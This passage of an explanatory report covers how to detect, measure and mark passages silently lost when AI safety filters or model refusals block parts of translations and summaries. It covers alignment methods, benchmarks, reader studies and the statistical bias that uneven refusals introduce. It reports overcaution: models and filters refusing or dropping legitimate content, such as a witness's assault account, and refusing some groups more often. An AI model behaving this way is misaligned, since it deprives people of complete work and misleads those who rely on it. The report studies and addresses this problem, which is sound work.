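| 4 of 30 | 0.13 | 0.13 | Rejected |
| 5 of 30 | 0.17 | 0.17 | Accepted |
| 20 of 30 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Accepted |
| 29 of 30 | 0.97 | 0.97 | Accepted |

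The check catches the original incident, but it would pass a chunk that had lost 25 of its 30 paragraphs, so it would never detect a single blocked or skipped paragraph.

Such low thresholds are probably justified. Yu's system handles several languages and scripts, and a complete Chinese translation can have about a third as many characters as its English source, so a minimum ratio of 0.40 would reject it. The system also translates mostly informal and literary text, where a model may merge short lines of dialogue, so checking paragraph retention alone would cause false alarms.

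Yu describes the thresholds as engineering settings drawn from one incident, not as a general standard. The software gave the correct result on all 14 of Yu's test cases for accepting or rejecting a reply, but Yu wrote those cases to test the rules, so they don't measure how often the check fails on real translations.

The check also skips any chunk with fewer than four paragraphs or 400 characters. If the lawyer's software sent the Turkish statement one paragraph at a time, the check would never run. Yu's separate test for missing text would still catch an empty reply, but not a one-sentence summary of the assault.

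### Why the length of a document reveals so little

Comparing the length of a whole translation with the length of its source can easily miss an omitted sentence, because complete translations vary in length too.

Suppose complete English translations of Turkish statements average 1.10 characters per source character, and the ratios follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08. These figures are invented, but any realistic spread has a similar effect. About 95% of complete translations would have a ratio between 0.94 and 1.26. A program that flagged everything below 0.94 would wrongly flag 2.3% of complete translations.

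The next table shows how often the program would flag a 200-sentence statement with sentences missing, if all the sentences are equally long.

| Sentences lost | Expected ratio | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.100 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 1.095 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1.073 | 4.9% |
| 29 | 0.941 | 50% |

Losing one sentence barely changes the result, and the loss of a five-sentence paragraph, such as the account of the assault, would still go unnoticed about 95% of the time.

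Checking each paragraph separately helps because one sentence is a larger share of a paragraph than of a whole document, but length ratios vary more for short texts. Suppose the standard deviation for paragraphs is 0.15, so the program flags ratios below 0.80. A paragraph that lost one of its five sentences would have an expected ratio of 0.88, and the program would flag it about 30% of the time. In a document with 40 complete paragraphs, the program would have a 60% chance of flagging at least one by mistake.

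### Matching sentences across languages

Text alignment can catch a single lost sentence, because it identifies source sentences that have no match in the translation. Most current methods use a multilingual embedding model, which turns a sentence into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages, so the list for "My neighbour drove me to hospital" should be close to the list for its Turkish translation.

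A typical program works in five steps:

1. It splits the source and the translation into sentences.
2. It computes an embedding for each sentence, and for short runs of neighbouring sentences, to allow for splits and merges.
3. It measures how similar the embeddings are, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones.
4. It looks for the cheapest way to pair the two texts in order. Poor matches cost more than good ones, and leaving a sentence unmatched costs a fixed penalty.
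5. It reports the source sentences that remain unmatched as possible omissions.

The size of the penalty matters a great deal. Suppose the Turkish says "He broke two of my fingers. My neighbour drove me to hospital", and the English has only the sentence about the neighbour. The program has two options:

- It can pair the two hospital sentences at a cost of 0.1 and pay the penalty for the unmatched sentence about the fingers.
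- It can treat the two Turkish sentences as one block and pair the block with the English sentence. This costs 0.4, because the meanings only partly overlap.

With a penalty of 0.2, leaving the fingers unmatched gives a total of 0.3, so the program reports a gap. With a penalty of 0.5, the total is 0.6, so the program selects the block and reports nothing. If the penalty is too low, the program also leaves good translations unmatched.

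SEGALE, the system presented in *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), adjusts the penalty for each document. It starts with a high penalty and lowers it in small steps until the share of unmatched sentences jumps or the average cost of a match drops too far. It then goes back one step and keeps that result.

In tests on translations from English into German and Spanish and from Japanese into Chinese, SEGALE left 0.7% of alignments unmatched when the translations were complete. After a random 10% of the translated sentences were deleted, it left 5.8% unmatched. If all of those were real gaps, SEGALE found a little over half of the deleted sentences. An older alignment tool left only 2.1% unmatched after the same deletions.

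SEGALE did better with surplus text. When the translation contained 10% more sentences than the source, SEGALE reported 11.2% unmatched. The difference may arise because the program can absorb a missing sentence into a neighbouring block, as in the example of the broken fingers.

At the 0.7% rate, the lawyer would get one or two false alarms in a 200-sentence statement. An interpreter could check those sentences in a few minutes, so the method would be useful even though it misses many gaps. But Turkish wasn't among the languages tested.

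Human translations are harder to align because translators restructure the text. Tekgürler aligned the Ottoman memoir with its published English translation using SentAlign, a program that can group sentences and discard those without a match. The program produced 755 pairs from 1,095 Ottoman sentences and 2,191 English ones. Most of the reduction may come from grouping, so a lower count is not evidence of missing text.

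### Finding cuts in a published Chinese translation

Researchers have also used alignment to find deliberate cuts by publishers. In *Where Have All the Paragraphs Gone?*, Streisand, Wustrow and Houmansadr (2023) studied books published in China with politically sensitive passages removed, usually without notice to the reader. Their program translates the Chinese edition back into English with Google's translation service. It then computes an embedding for every paragraph and finds the best one-to-one match between the original and the back-translation, rejecting pairs below a set similarity.

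The program repeats this for the sentences within each matched pair of paragraphs. It marks unmatched sentences as possible cuts and sentences with low similarity as possible changes, and a person checks them.

Streisand and colleagues tried it on one chapter of Sabina Knight's *Chinese Literature: A Very Short Introduction*. They counted five removed paragraphs and 31 removed sentences, including those in the paragraphs. They counted a sentence once for each topic it covered. The cuts concerned subjects including the Nobel laureate Gao Xingjian, the Tiananmen massacre, Mao Zedong and the Cultural Revolution. One removed sentence was about book censorship.

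The paper gives no accuracy rate. The count shows that the method can find real cuts, but not how many others it missed or how many false alarms the human checkers had to dismiss.

Streisand and colleagues describe one source of false alarms. The program can match each sentence with only one other, so if a translator splits a sentence in two, the program marks half of it as missing. They suggest joining an unmatched sentence to its neighbour and checking whether the similarity rises. Programs that can match blocks of sentences, such as SEGALE, handle this case.

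Translating the text back adds another risk, because the translation service may remove passages too. *Lost in Translation*, a study of four Chinese translation services and Microsoft's Bing Translate, found more than 10,000 rules that remove part or all of a translation. All the services except Alibaba's did this silently. If the service drops a sentence from the back-translation, the program will report a cut that isn't in the book. Comparing the two languages directly with multilingual embeddings avoids this problem.

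### Quality scores and missing words

Many developers already score translations with automatic quality metrics, but these may miss omissions. Wang, Ding and colleagues deleted one or two sentences from translations and concluded that MetricX-24, a metric from Google, couldn't reliably detect the loss, with or without a human translation for comparison. SEGALE therefore gives every unmatched sentence the worst possible score before it averages the rest.

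In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) studied smaller omissions, down to one or two words. They collected translations in 18 language directions from a small model of the No Language Left Behind project, deliberately including many bad ones, and had professional translators mark the missing words. They then tested how well different methods rank translations by how much is missing. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

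| Method | What it measures | Score for omissions |
|---|---|---|
| ALTI-T | How much each source word contributed to the translation | 0.77 |
| Attn-OT | Whether the model's attention to the source looks abnormal | 0.70 |
| XNLI | Whether each text implies the other | 0.65 |
| LaBSE | Similarity of the two embeddings | 0.64 |
| COMET-QE | Estimated translation quality | 0.59 |
| Seq-Logprob | The model's confidence in its output | 0.56 |

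The quality metric, COMET-QE, was only slightly better than chance. The two best methods require access to the translation model's inner workings. Companies such as Anthropic and Google don't give customers that access to their commercial models, but developers who run an open model themselves could use these methods.

Accuracy also varies by language. XNLI did well for widely used languages such as German and Arabic but fell close to chance for Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. The other methods that rely on a separate model mostly lost accuracy as well, so readers of less common languages would get less protection.

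HalOmi also shows that detection methods can perform differently on artificially produced errors. Dale and colleagues weakened the model's connection to the source text to produce more errors. On those errors, ALTI-T's score fell from 0.77 to 0.62 and XNLI became the best method. This is a reason for caution about SEGALE's figures, which come from randomly deleted sentences. A model that avoids violent passages may add a smooth transition to cover the gap, while random deletion adds nothing.

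Later researchers have used the same data. *OTTAWA* (2024) tested a method on it that matches individual words instead of whole sentences.

### Asking a language model what is missing

A developer can also give a language model both texts and ask what is missing. Streisand and colleagues tried this with an early version of ChatGPT, which identified a passage missing from a short Chinese translation. In larger tests, models were much worse at noticing missing text than added text.

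*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asking them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. The score, F1, combines the share of missing lines the model found with the share of its answers that were correct, so a model can't do well by listing everything.

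Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score, 71.2%. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested found nearly all the inserted lines, scoring about 99.5%.

Later scores are higher for some material. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a study of automatically reproducing published experiments, reran the benchmark with Claude 4 Sonnet. The table gives a range for code because the two versions of the test program produced different results.

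| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, in *Croissant Tasks* | 98.6% | 100% | 23.4–44.7% |

Finding missing text is a nearly solved problem for poems and numbers. For code, Claude 4 Sonnet gave many false alarms. Depending on the test program, it listed an average of 13 or 26 lines per document as missing when fewer than four were missing. The website for the benchmark, *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still lists the original 2025 models at the top and gives no scores for the newest ones.

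These results probably overstate how well a model would find omissions in a translation. In AbsenceBench the two texts are in the same language and match word for word except for the missing lines. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could find those lines. A translation shares almost no words with its source, so the model has to compare meanings.

Fu and colleagues also found that models were worse at identifying missing lines when a smaller share of the lines was missing, especially in poems and number sequences. They suggest that a model can list the missing lines in one run when the gap is long, but is repeatedly interrupted when the gaps are scattered. A safety filter that removes one paragraph from a long statement therefore leaves the kind of document on which the models did worst.

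Fu and colleagues think the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to others in the text. A deleted line leaves nothing in the edited copy for attention to connect to. When they put a "missing line" marker at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. But a checker can't add such markers without knowing where the gaps are.

Reasoning at length before answering helped less. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it improved scores by about 8% but added about 8,000 tokens per document, more than the length of the two texts combined. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were rewriting the whole document to find what was missing.

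Newer models still have related weaknesses. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a frontier model reviewed lists of acceptable answers. It detected wrongly included items at a higher rate than it raised false alarms. For missing items, its detection rate was no higher than its false-alarm rate, and on one set of lists it was lower. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine recent models on photographs with an essential part of an object removed. They detected the absence in 40% to 70% of cases, compared with 98% for people. Although this test used photographs rather than documents, it suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to older models or to text.

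Safety measures may also cause a language model to fail as a checker. To find the missing paragraph about the assault, the model has to read it in the source, so the filter that blocked the translation could block the check too. Software that treats an empty answer as "nothing missing" would then accept the incomplete translation. An embedding model run on the developer's own computer doesn't have this problem, since it writes no text and needs no outside service.

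### Why a summary needs a list

All these methods work better for translations than for summaries, which leave out most of their source by design. If software aligned a one-page summary with a 50-page ruling, it would report nearly the whole ruling as missing.

Counting still helps before the software merges the summaries of each chunk. If it cuts a ruling into 14 chunks and summarizes each one, it can check that all 14 summaries contain text and that every request ended normally. This check catches a blocked chunk, but not a summary that calls an assault a "dispute".

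To find that kind of omission, the checker needs a list of facts that the summary must include. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using clinical notes, which condense a conversation between doctor and patient much as a summary condenses a document. They made 500 notes with one known error each. They removed a fact from about 300 and added or changed something in the rest.

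A language model first judged each note against the transcript, using eight variations of the question and scoring method. Its scores correctly ranked a flawed note against its correct version in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or change, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Chance would give 50%. The best of the scored variations flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete ones, which makes it almost useless in practice.

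Different wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt improvement didn't solve the problem. Performance improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note, because a listed fact gives the model something specific to look for.

Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this method. One uses separate requests to list the facts, grade their importance and check them. It flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of complete notes, and it lists the missing fact with each flag. The other does everything in one long request. It flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of complete notes, at about a tenth of the cost per note.

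Both methods still missed most omissions, and false alarms would accumulate over many summaries. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries have a serious omission. At these rates, separate requests would find about 12 of them and wrongly flag about 26 complete summaries. A single request would find about 18 and wrongly flag 59. Court staff could review the 38 or 77 flagged summaries, but the court couldn't treat the rest as complete.

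The quality of the list matters as much as the check. A simple version listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of complete notes, because no real note includes every detail. Someone has to decide which facts are essential. Without written grading rules, two frontier models that graded the importance of the same details agreed only slightly more often than chance. The rules made their judgements much more consistent.

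Doctors' notes weren't a reliable list either. Fox and colleagues checked 98 of them against their transcripts and found significant discrepancies, often missing facts, in every one.

A court could write the rules for summaries of criminal rulings itself. They might require every summary to mention the offence, any use of force, any injuries, any sexual element and the sentence. A model would then extract those facts from the ruling and look for each one in the summary. If a safety filter blocks the extraction, an injury left out of the summary will also be missing from the list of facts, and the check won't detect the omission. The software therefore also has to check the stop reason of each checking request.

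Both of Fox and colleagues' methods also usually failed to flag a removed fact when the note still mentioned it elsewhere. That is less serious if the reader can still find the fact, but a lawyer may not be able to tell from a passing reference to "the injury" what the injury was.

### The methods compared

The figures in this table come from different tests, so they show roughly what to expect from each method and don't rank them precisely.

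| Method | Cost | False alarms | Smallest gap it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop reasons | Almost none | Rare | One blocked request |
| Numbered segments | A few extra tokens per segment | When the model merges segments or loses numbers | One segment |
| Yu's thresholds | Almost none | Not measured, probably rare | About 26 of 30 equal paragraphs |
| Document length | Almost none | 2.3% of complete documents in the invented example | About 29 of 200 sentences, half the time |
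| Alignment with embeddings | Low; needs a small model | 0.7% of alignments in complete translations | One sentence, though many escape |
| Asking a language model to compare | At least the tokens of both texts, often far more | Few for poems, many for code | One line, if both texts are in the same language |
| List of required facts | One long request or several per document | 2.7% to 6.2% of complete clinical notes | One fact, found 25% to 37% of the time |

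A translation program can check the stop reason and count the numbered segments for every chunk, then run alignment on the chunks that pass. In the lawyer's case, the stop reason would reveal a filter block, and the segment count would reveal a paragraph that the model skipped. Alignment would have a fair chance of finding a single missing sentence. All three checks would probably miss the softened "hurt my hand", but a list of required facts that included the two broken fingers would have a better chance of catching it.

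## What readers notice and how gaps affect later work

People who read a translation without its source miss most of the omissions in it. No published experiment appears to have tested whether readers notice text that a safety measure removed, so the evidence comes from accidental omissions by translation and summarization software.

### Reading a translation alone

The closest test is in Popović (2020), *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output*. Systems from Google, Microsoft and Amazon translated 222 English film and product reviews into Croatian and Serbian. Native speakers of those languages who were fluent in English first read only the translations and typed "XXX" wherever something seemed to be missing. About two weeks later, they repeated the task with the English text available.

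Of all the gaps the readers marked, they noticed 71.5% only when they had the English source and 9.3% both with and without it. The other 19.2% were false alarms from the first reading, when they didn't have the source. Without the source, the readers noticed only about one in nine real omissions. About two thirds of the gaps they suspected didn't exist, so a reader's feeling that something is missing is weak evidence.

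Unlike most readers of a translation, these readers had instructions to look for gaps. But some of the omissions were tiny. The one Popović prints is a missing "which". A missing paragraph is much larger but not necessarily easier to notice, because the remaining sentences are still grammatical and the only clue is a jump in the story.

The results also bear on Tekgürler's argument that mistakes stand out, whereas code can hide an untranslated sentence by skipping to the next one. Tekgürler adds that a few missing sentences become easier to overlook as models accept longer texts, and that those sentences may be the ones a victim of violence needed others to read. Popović's readers found many mistakes without seeing the source. Of the words with a seriously wrong meaning, 45% made no sense to them and another 25% were slightly hard to understand. The remaining 30% read smoothly, so mistakes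 stand out less than Tekgürler suggests, though Tekgürler is right that omissions are harder to see.

Readers also trust fluent text more than they should. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, a pilot study with 89 people, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) found that readers strongly disliked a clumsy translation but were much less bothered by a misleading one. Clumsy wording used to be a useful warning. Ustaszewski (2019) notes in *Exploring Adequacy Errors in Neural Machine Translation* that older systems' output often read badly where its meaning was wrong, while neural systems can drop content from an otherwise flawless sentence. Current language models produce even more fluent text.

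### Having the source isn't enough

A source text helps only readers who understand it. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 452 visitors at a language museum in Washington. To help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps and find a lost item, the visitors read four short Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two pictures each one described. Two of the translations contained errors. In one, the Spanish for "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages" became "Write letters and signs of many languages", which pointed to a wall of handwritten notes instead of a decorated floor.

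Visitors with good Spanish noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not wrong meanings. Those with no Spanish noticed none of the errors, not even the clumsy English that other English speakers had spotted when the researchers checked the material. The misleading errors made visitors with some or no Spanish choose the wrong picture more often, but the type of error did not significantly affect how confident people felt.

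The errors were mostly changed words, so the experiment provides little evidence about whole missing passages. Visitors also learned after each choice whether it was right. Those who had been misled were more likely to report comparing the two texts, although comparing didn't help unless they knew Spanish. But nobody tells the lawyer with the Turkish statement that her note about the witness is wrong, so she has no reason to start comparing.

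Even people who know both languages miss errors. In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, Yamada had 28 Japanese students correct a Google translation of a Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs, with the English beside it. They had a week and fixed 68% of the serious errors. In an earlier round with Google's previous system, students had fixed 77.7%. The newer translation started with 10 serious errors instead of 31, so the final text was better even though students missed a larger share of the errors.

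Yamada's figures cover all kinds of error. In *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2022) describe omissions and additions that three human raters had all overlooked, and they call finding such errors by hand "tedious". In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023), bilingual readers of Portuguese texts and their English translations caught more of the serious errors when software highlighted phrases that differed in meaning.

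### Doctors and AI-written notes

Doctors who review AI summaries usually have the patient's record, and they do find omissions. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patient charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five invented statements.

That is about 0.3 omissions per summary, and it may be an undercount. In their own study, Lin and colleagues used software to pick the ten likeliest omissions from each of 25 summaries, and two doctors checked each candidate against the full record. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions. The two studies used different summaries and standards, so the difference doesn't measure how much clinicians miss. But it's much easier to judge whether a particular fact should have been included than to read a smooth summary and notice what is missing.

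Doctors also use AI scribes, which draft a note from the audio of a consultation. They often check these notes mainly against their own memory. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited a random selection of their own notes, a method that can't catch an omission if the clinician has also forgotten what was left out. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use these tools, criticizes studies of scribes in everyday use for measuring time and workload but not whether clinicians catch the errors.

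A doctor who discussed suicide with a patient that morning would probably notice if the draft note left it out. A colleague who takes over the patient a month later has only the note to go on. The lawyer, like the colleague, has only the AI's output to go on from the start.

### How a gap becomes a finding

The lawyer writes that the witness gives no account of an assault, which is false. She could truthfully write that the English translation doesn't mention one. Her claim follows from this only if the translation is complete, and few people check because translations normally are.

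The inference fails more often when the software loses more accounts. Suppose that 50 of 100 witness statements describe an assault, and that a filter removes the description from the translations of 15 of them. The lawyer then has 65 translations that don't mention an assault, including 15 from witnesses who described one. If she records "no assault mentioned" for all 65, she is wrong about 23% of them.

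Later steps make the mistake harder to undo. Suppose she has a language model summarize the English translation for the case file. If she asks it whether the witness reports any violence, the answer will be no, which is correct for the text the model received. Comparing the summary with the translation would not reveal the omission. Even *COVERAGE-TRACE*, a method designed to find omissions, would miss it. The method replaces one fact in the source and measures whether the summary becomes less likely, but the source here is the English translation, which contains no assault to replace.

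A colleague who joins the case reads the summary but not the translation. Months later, the witness describes the assault at a hearing. The filter had mistakenly blocked that part of her statement, so it is missing from the English version. Anyone who compares that version with her testimony will see what looks like a serious new allegation, and may suspect that she made it up.

Omissions also affect search. If the law firm builds its search index from English translations, a search for "assault" won't return this statement, and the results will look the same as if the witness had never mentioned an assault. People also tend to search archives for the kinds of events that set off filters. An archive could be missing only 0.5% of its sentences but a third of its accounts of rape, so the overall rate would understate the gap for a researcher looking for those accounts.

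Some documented cases come from research. In *Translate, then Detect*, the classifier never received English versions of the refused social media posts. In Zhu and colleagues' interviews with survivors of firearm violence, a list of themes based only on the passages the models accepted would understate how important race and sexual activity were to the men.

Gaps can also affect what later software learns. Lin and colleagues trained OmitEHR's model to recognize which facts belong in a hospital summary, using thousands of summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. If they had used AI summaries that left out accounts of abuse, the model would probably have learned that such accounts don't belong in a summary, and it would have been less likely to flag a missing one.

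### When the blocked records differ from the rest

Safety filters block records because of what they contain, so the remaining records are a skewed sample. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". If a filter blocked records at random, a researcher would have less data but could still estimate most proportions fairly well.

The size of the error is easy to work out. Suppose a share π of all records has a sensitive trait, such as a description of sexual violence. A filter blocks a share *b*₁ of the records with the trait and a share *b*₀ of those without it. The records that get through consist of π(1 − *b*₁) with the trait and (1 − π)(1 − *b*₀) without it. Among them, the share with the trait is:

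π(1 − *b*₁) / [π(1 − *b*₁) + (1 − π)(1 − *b*₀)]

Suppose 200 of 1,000 witness statements describe sexual violence, and a filter blocks 30% of those and 1% of the others. That leaves 932 statements, of which 140 describe sexual violence. A researcher counting them would estimate the share at 15% instead of 20%, which is a quarter too low, even though the filter removed less than 7% of the statements.

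The next table varies the block rate for sensitive statements and keeps the other figures the same.

| Sensitive statements blocked | All statements blocked | Share the researcher finds (true share 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 20.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 18.5% |
| 30% | 6.8% | 15.0% |
| 60% | 12.8% | 9.2% |

In the first row, both kinds of statement have the same block rate, and the estimate is correct. The bias comes from the difference between the two rates, so readers can't detect it from the overall share of blocked records.

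Real refusals can distort a sample much more. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models about situations such as renting a room to someone with a mental health condition, who was either American or North Korean. Only Llama 3.1 refused. It answered 40 of 60 prompts about Americans and 17 of 60 about North Koreans, so North Koreans made up half of the prompts but 30% of the answers. When the prompts asked what action to take, Llama answered 27 about Americans and two about North Koreans, which reduced the North Korean share of the answers to 7%.

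Different block rates can also make identical collections look different. Suppose two offices hold the same mix of statements, 20% of which describe sexual violence, and one translates them into French and the other into German. If the model refuses those statements at the rates Wuhrmann and colleagues measured for Llama (13.6% into French and 1.9% into German) and refuses nothing else, 17.8% of the French translations will describe sexual violence, compared with 19.7% of the German ones. Someone might then look for a real-world cause of a difference that came from the refusals.

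A researcher who knows how many records are missing can limit the damage. In the example with 1,000 statements, 68 are missing, and 140 of the remaining 932 describe sexual violence. If none of the missing statements describes it, the true share is 14%. If all of them do, it is 20.8%. The true share must lie between those figures, whichever statements the filter blocked. To narrow the range, someone could read a sample of the blocked statements in the original language and estimate the block rates for statements that describe sexual violence and for those that don't. In this example the rates are 30% and 1%, so dividing the remaining 140 and 792 statements by 0.70 and 0.99 gives the original 200 and 800.

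All of this assumes that a blocked record disappears completely, but in the lawyer's case only one paragraph disappears and the rest of the statement stays in the dataset. A researcher would then record 60 statements as containing no sexual violence when they do, and would find a share of 14%, slightly worse than the 15% found when whole records disappear. Because no records would be missing, the researcher would have no sign that the estimate needed correcting.

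### What researchers do with refused texts

Many researchers exclude refusals from their analysis. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on contested subjects while keeping the writer's meaning. The edits still tended to shift the opinion, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. The models refused some requests because the original text was offensive, and the researchers dropped these cases "to avoid biasing our results".

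GPT-OSS 20B refused 8.89% of requests to improve posts. The refusal rate for every other combination of model and task was below 2%, and the lowest was 0.07%.

Removing the refusals makes sense for the study's main question of how an edit changes the opinion in a post. A refusal contains no edit, so scoring its views on gun control would produce a meaningless number. Tsirtsis and colleagues also published the refusal rates for each model and task. Their statistical analysis accounted for whether the original post was for or against the issue, which should reduce the distortion if a model refused one side more often.

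But removing refusals can introduce a bias as well as prevent one. If the models refused the most hostile posts, the results describe what happens to milder ones. The researchers also left out edited posts that switched sides, and their conclusions held when they put those posts back. Refused posts can't be put back because they have no edited version. But a researcher could check the originals to see whether the refused posts were more extreme than the others or came mostly from one side.

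The refusals would be the most important result if the question were whether writing assistants influence debate. If a platform's assistant polished one side's posts and declined to help the other, it would influence the debate even if every edit preserved the writer's meaning.

Kashif and colleagues argue that dropping refusals from bias tests hides the fact that a model serves one group less often. Including the refusals didn't solve the problem. They scored refusals and answers together using seven common methods, including word lists and language models as judges, and none detected the difference in refusals. A polite refusal contains no insults, so most of the methods that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones treated it as unbiased. With one word list, answers about North Koreans scored 2.16 times as high for bias as answers about Americans. Including the refusals lowered this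 ratio to 1.95, so Llama appeared less biased against the group it refused more often.

Another word list seemed to detect the refusals, but only because it included "can" and the software had split "can't" in two.

Equally small details can distort a count of refusals. The researchers' first search looked for "can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed twenty of Llama's refusals of North Korean prompts, which had a curly one. Without a correction, those refusals would have stayed in the data as answers, and the refusal rate for North Korean prompts would have looked 1.15 times as high as for American ones instead of 1.76 times.

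*The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. The researchers gave models a personality questionnaire and recorded each refusal as a missing answer, without guessing the answer. They scored a trait only if the model had answered at least 14 of its 16 questions, and discarded the whole profile if any trait fell short. Llama refused 37 of 1,500 questions (2.5%) but lost five of its 15 profiles. Strict rules like these avoid invented data, but they can let a few refusals remove much of the real data.

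Researchers who study refusals naturally count them as results. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models to study how they refuse. In 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and the researchers received only an error. They reported these cases alongside the rest and compared them to a "maximally bare refusal".

Whether a study can reasonably drop refused texts depends on its claim and on the number of refusals. If the result is a percentage, dropping refusals can change it by at most the share dropped, which is negligible at a refusal rate of 0.07% but almost nine percentage points at 8.89%. The rate also has to be low in every group the study compares, since a low average can hide a high rate in one of them. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend publishing each group's refusal rate next to the scores for the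 answers.

Dropping blocked testimonies is very hard to defend in a study of how many testimonies describe rape, because those descriptions probably caused the blocks. The researcher should at least publish the number of blocked testimonies and the range of possible results. If the omissions are silent, the researcher can't do even this, because nobody has counted the blocked testimonies.

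## Marking, filling and reporting gaps

Software that finds a gap can report it to the reader, fill it, or both. Government agencies, editors and court reporters have marked missing text for decades, and developers can use most of their rules.

### Deletions in government records and old manuscripts

Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request federal records, and agencies may withhold parts that fall under any of nine exemptions, such as the one for personal privacy. The Department of Justice's *Segregating and Marking Documents for Release* explains how agencies must mark these deletions. Agencies have had to show how much they deleted since 1996, and a 2007 law also requires them to name the exemption. Where technically feasible, they put this information at the place of the deletion.

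Agencies can black out the text, put brackets around the space or draw a box. The department tells them not to "white out" text, because a requester may not be able to see where the deletion is or how long it is. A silent omission in a translation is worse, because it doesn't leave a space.

When the FBI withholds whole pages, it can put a form in their place. One such form, a *FOIA/PA Deleted Page Information Sheet*, lists three pages as withheld "at this location in the file" and has a checkbox for each exemption. Under the U.S. Code, an agency that denies a request must name the people responsible and make a reasonable effort to estimate how much it withheld.

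Scholars who publish digital editions often use the tags of the Text Encoding Initiative (TEI). One of these, *&lt;gap&gt;*, marks a point where the editor left something out or couldn't read or hear it. For example, `<gap quantity="4" unit="chars" reason="illegible"/>` means four characters are illegible. Suggested reasons include "inaudible", "editorial" and "sampling". The list has no entry for safety filters, but editors can add their own reasons, so a translation program could write `<gap quantity="1" unit="paragraph" reason="safety-filter"/>`. TEI also has attributes for who is responsible and how certain they are.

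TEI has a separate tag for text that someone deleted from the original document. Translations similarly need to distinguish a gap in the source, such as an illegible step in a scanned manual, from a gap that a filter caused.

### "Inaudible" and other notes in transcripts

In US federal courts, the Judicial Conference's *Guide to Judiciary Policy* requires a transcript to contain nearly everything said in the proceeding. If a judge strikes testimony from the record, the transcript still includes the testimony, along with the order to strike it. Reporters may write "inaudible" or "indiscernible" only when they can't possibly transcribe the words. An equivalent rule for translation software would require it to try other ways of translating a passage before marking a gap.

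The word in the brackets matters too. AAERT's *Transcriber Tips*, from an association of court reporters and transcribers, argues that "inaudible" is usually the wrong term, because the transcriber can hear the speech but can't make out the words. It recommends "indiscernible" and advises asking a second listener before giving up. If a translation program labelled a blocked paragraph "illegible", the mistake would be more serious, because the reader might think nobody could recover the text.

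Oral historians sometimes leave text out without marking the gap. Under the Columbia Center for Oral History Research's *Oral History Transcription Style Guide* (2022), transcribers write "[unclear]" where they can't decipher a word and "these pages closed" where part of an interview is temporarily closed to the public. But if an interviewee asks to remove a passage, the centre removes it without a note. It treats the interviewee as a co-author with the final say, and it tells readers in the preface that the interviewee has reviewed and edited the transcript. This exception depends on the speaker's consent, which a safety filter doesn't have; the witness in the Turkish statement never asked anyone to remove her account of the assault.

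### Swear words in speech and translation services

Some speech and translation services already let developers choose between marking and deleting text, though only for single words. Azure Translator, for example, has four profanity settings, which Microsoft illustrates with a Spanish exclamation that has a placeholder for the swear word.

| Setting | English result |
|---|---|
| No action (default) | What a [swear word] car |
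| Marked with asterisks | `What a *** car` |
| Marked with tags | The swear word stays, with a tag on either side |
| Deleted | What a car |

The last version has no sign of a deletion and could pass for a compliment.

Amazon's transcription service similarly lets developers mask, remove or tag words on a list they supply, according to the China edition of Amazon Web Services' *Using custom vocabulary filters to delete, mask, or flag words*. Tagging leaves the word in the transcript and records the match in separate data, so the reader still gets the whole sentence if a later program discards that data.

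Developers don't fully control masking. Amazon masks "racially sensitive terms" automatically unless the customer asks technical support to stop. In interviews like those with the survivors of firearm violence, this would mask a slur that the men used without hostility. According to Microsoft's *Display text formatting with speech to text*, Azure's speech service masks profanity by default, and Microsoft reserves the right to mask or remove any word it considers inappropriate, whatever the developer's setting. The service is therefore somewhat more filtered than the volunteer on Microsoft's forum suggested to the developer of the therapy tool.

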